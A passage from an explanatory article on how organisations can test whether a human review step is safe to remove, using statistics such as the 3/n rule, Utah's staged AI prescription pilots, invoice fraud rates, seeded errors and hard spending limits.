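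Auditors later examine random samples from both groups with equal care. Otherwise, the group without the check could appear to have fewer errors only because nobody looked for them.

How long to wait before the audit depends on the kind of work. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) notes that errors in software surface quickly, while work such as law needs a qualified person to verify it. A bug in a checkout page may show up within minutes, but a false invoice for an inspection may never be discovered unless someone asks the maintenance supervisor whether the inspector came.

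The company also needs to write a stopping rule before the trial starts, before anyone gets used to the time saved. It could restore the check after a single confirmed fraud, or when errors in the skipped group cost $5,000 more than expected from the reviewed group's rate. Stopping after any error would end almost every trial, because reviewed invoices contain errors too.

This method works well for common mistakes. If 2% of reviewed invoices and 3% of unreviewed ones contain a pricing error, the company needs to audit about 3,800 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

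Comparing invoices with and without the review doesn't work for rare losses. Suppose that 70 of every 100,000 invoices cause a loss with the review and 85 without it. The difference is the 15 losses that only this review prevents at the invented company. Detecting that difference takes about 540,000 invoices in each group, or more than ten years of the company's invoices in total. Yet those 15 losses would cost the company $300,000 a year.

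### What a quiet trial can prove

A manager may prefer to switch off the check for a few months and see whether anything goes wrong. If nothing does, the company can use a short calculation to see how much it has learned.

Let p be the chance that any one item fails, and suppose that failures are independent. The chance of seeing none in n items is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

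**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

**p ≈ 3/n**

After 100 items without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. One failure in n items raises the upper limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n.

Utah's newest prescription pilot shows what this means in practice. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year trial in which AI issues new prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. The physicians' role shrinks in stages:

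| Patients | What physicians do | Highest failure rate still possible after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 3% |
| Up to the 500th | Review each prescription afterwards | 0.6% |
| Everyone after that | Review a sample | Depends on the sample |

Published accounts differ on the details. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), quoting the company, describes two physicians independently approving each of the first prescriptions and a monthly 10% sample in the last stage. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) mentions one physician and a weekly sample. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the second stage covers about 500 more patients, which would lower its limit to 0.5%.

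The limits also depend on what counts as a failure. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier cases. At that rate, they would disagree with up to four of the first 100 prescriptions, so a run of 100 without failures is realistic only if "failure" means something serious, such as harm to a patient.

ABC News reports that Nolla's rules for moving to the next stage include 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. This is a good stopping rule because it combines a common outcome with a rare one, but 100 patients is a small sample for measuring either. With 100 patients, a system that physicians agree with only 92% of the time would still have about an 18% chance of reaching 95% agreement. Even if none of 500 patients had a serious reaction, the true rate could still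 be one in 167, or 60 in 10,000.

This uncertainty is probably acceptable for acne creams. Doctors have used these treatments for decades, so the 500 patients aren't the only evidence that the creams are safe. The AI can choose only from preapproved treatments, and a patient whose skin reacts badly can stop using the cream and message a physician. The company also says it tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, though tests on past cases can't show how new patients will react.

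The last stage will detect fewer errors. Suppose the AI treats 1,000 patients a month and writes unsuitable prescriptions for five of them. A 10% sample has only a 41% chance of including any of those five. The company says physicians will also review every case with a side effect, which helps if the patient reports the side effect.

The refill pilot has larger early stages. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a first stage in which physicians check the AI's decisions on 250 patients as it makes them, and a second in which they check 1,000 more afterwards. If all 1,250 go well, the limit is 0.24%. But Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in the second stage. If that means 100 of the 1,000, the limit rises to about 0.9%, because only reviewed cases count towards n.

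### A fraud in one of every 100,000 payments

Purchasing fraud can be much rarer than a bad prescription and cost far more. Suppose that a company makes 100,000 payments a year, and that one in every 100,000 is a fraud that only the human reviewer would stop. If the company switches off the review for three months, or 25,000 payments, there is a 78% chance that no such fraud occurs. The trial will probably reveal no problem, even though the company has lost its only protection against these frauds.

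To rule out a fraud rate above one in 100,000 payments, a company that makes 100,000 payments a year would need three years, or 300,000 payments, without a fraud. If the rate is one in 100,000 and each fraud costs $500,000, the company loses an average of $5 per payment during that time, although in most months it loses nothing.

Even three years may not be enough, because somebody has to discover the fraud. In the ACFE's survey, the median fraud ran for 12 months before anyone detected it. The company could judge its three-month trial a success while already paying a fake supplier.

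The 3/n rule also assumes that failures are independent, which is reasonable for acne patients but not for fraud. A fraudster who gets one false invoice through will usually send more, much like the person who sent the SBA 85 loan applications. Frauds therefore come in clusters with long gaps between them, so a period without fraud is even weaker evidence of low risk than the formula suggests.

A company can use seeded errors to test whether its reviewers would notice a one-in-100,000 fraud. It can plant 100 imitations this year instead of waiting for a real case. It still has to estimate how often the real fraud occurs, which requires data from other companies or its insurer.

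### What these tests miss

None of these tests measures deterrence. In a randomised trial, an employee planning a false invoice doesn't know whether it will be reviewed, so the threat of review still applies to every invoice. That threat disappears only when the company removes the check and people find out. The trial can therefore make removal look safer than it is.

Fraudsters can also adapt once they learn that nobody reviews invoices under $1,000. They can then send invoices for $950, which they had no reason to do during the trial. A company can anticipate some of this by paying outsiders to attack the new process. In the refill pilot, outside testers found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to trick the AI. The state concluded that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users and that the system completely blocks controlled drugs. That standard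 is reasonable for people renewing blood pressure pills, but accounts payable also has to withstand people who are trying to cheat it.

Staff lose skill too slowly for it to show up in a trial, especially while they still review 90% of the invoices. Two years after removing the check, the company may find that nobody remembers how to do it. Having a few people review a small random sample that includes planted bad invoices would keep them in practice and measure their skill. Fraudsters would also still run some risk of being caught, whatever the invoice amount.

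Finally, people work differently when they know they're being tested. The airport's screeners knew about the fake threats. The fakes also made threats seem more common than they are, which is partly why airports use them. So a catch rate measured with seeds may fall if the company stops seeding. Keeping the seeds secret would give a more accurate rate for a while, but clerks would feel deceived when they found out. It's better to tell them that seeds exist, without saying when or where.

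Seeding can also create a false sense of safety. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only see fake threats may assume a bag is harmless once the system tells them it contains no fake. They recommend adding frequent covert tests, which also cover hand searches and other work that the software can't test.

### When testing costs too much

Testing takes time, and some checks cost too little to justify a test. Suppose that preparing 100 seeds and tracing the results takes 100 hours, or $5,000 at $50 an hour. That is worth spending to decide whether to keep a review that costs $200,000 a year. But if managers approve 1,000 office purchases a year, each under $50, and take two minutes per approval, the check costs about $1,700 a year, so the test would cost about as much as three years of approvals.

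In that case, a hard limit works better. The company can set each employee's card to decline any purchase above $50 and any that would take the month's total above $200. This caps the loss without anyone having to review purchases. Hard limits suit any action whose normal range is narrow and known, and the company can test one in minutes by trying to exceed it. They do little to stop fraud that stays within the normal range.

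Making the action reversible works better when normal amounts vary widely but mistakes show up quickly. For example, a file system can keep deleted files for 30 days, and a company can hold payments to new accounts for a day. The company should test that the undo works by restoring a few files. It can't treat a payment as reversible once the money has gone, since more than half of the victims in the ACFE's survey recovered nothing.

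Suspending a check against a rare but ruinous loss, even for a trial, could cost more than years of reviewing. A company that phones suppliers to confirm changed bank details therefore shouldn't skip a random 10% of the calls to see what happens. It can instead send its own staff fake requests to change a supplier's account and count how often they call the supplier to confirm.
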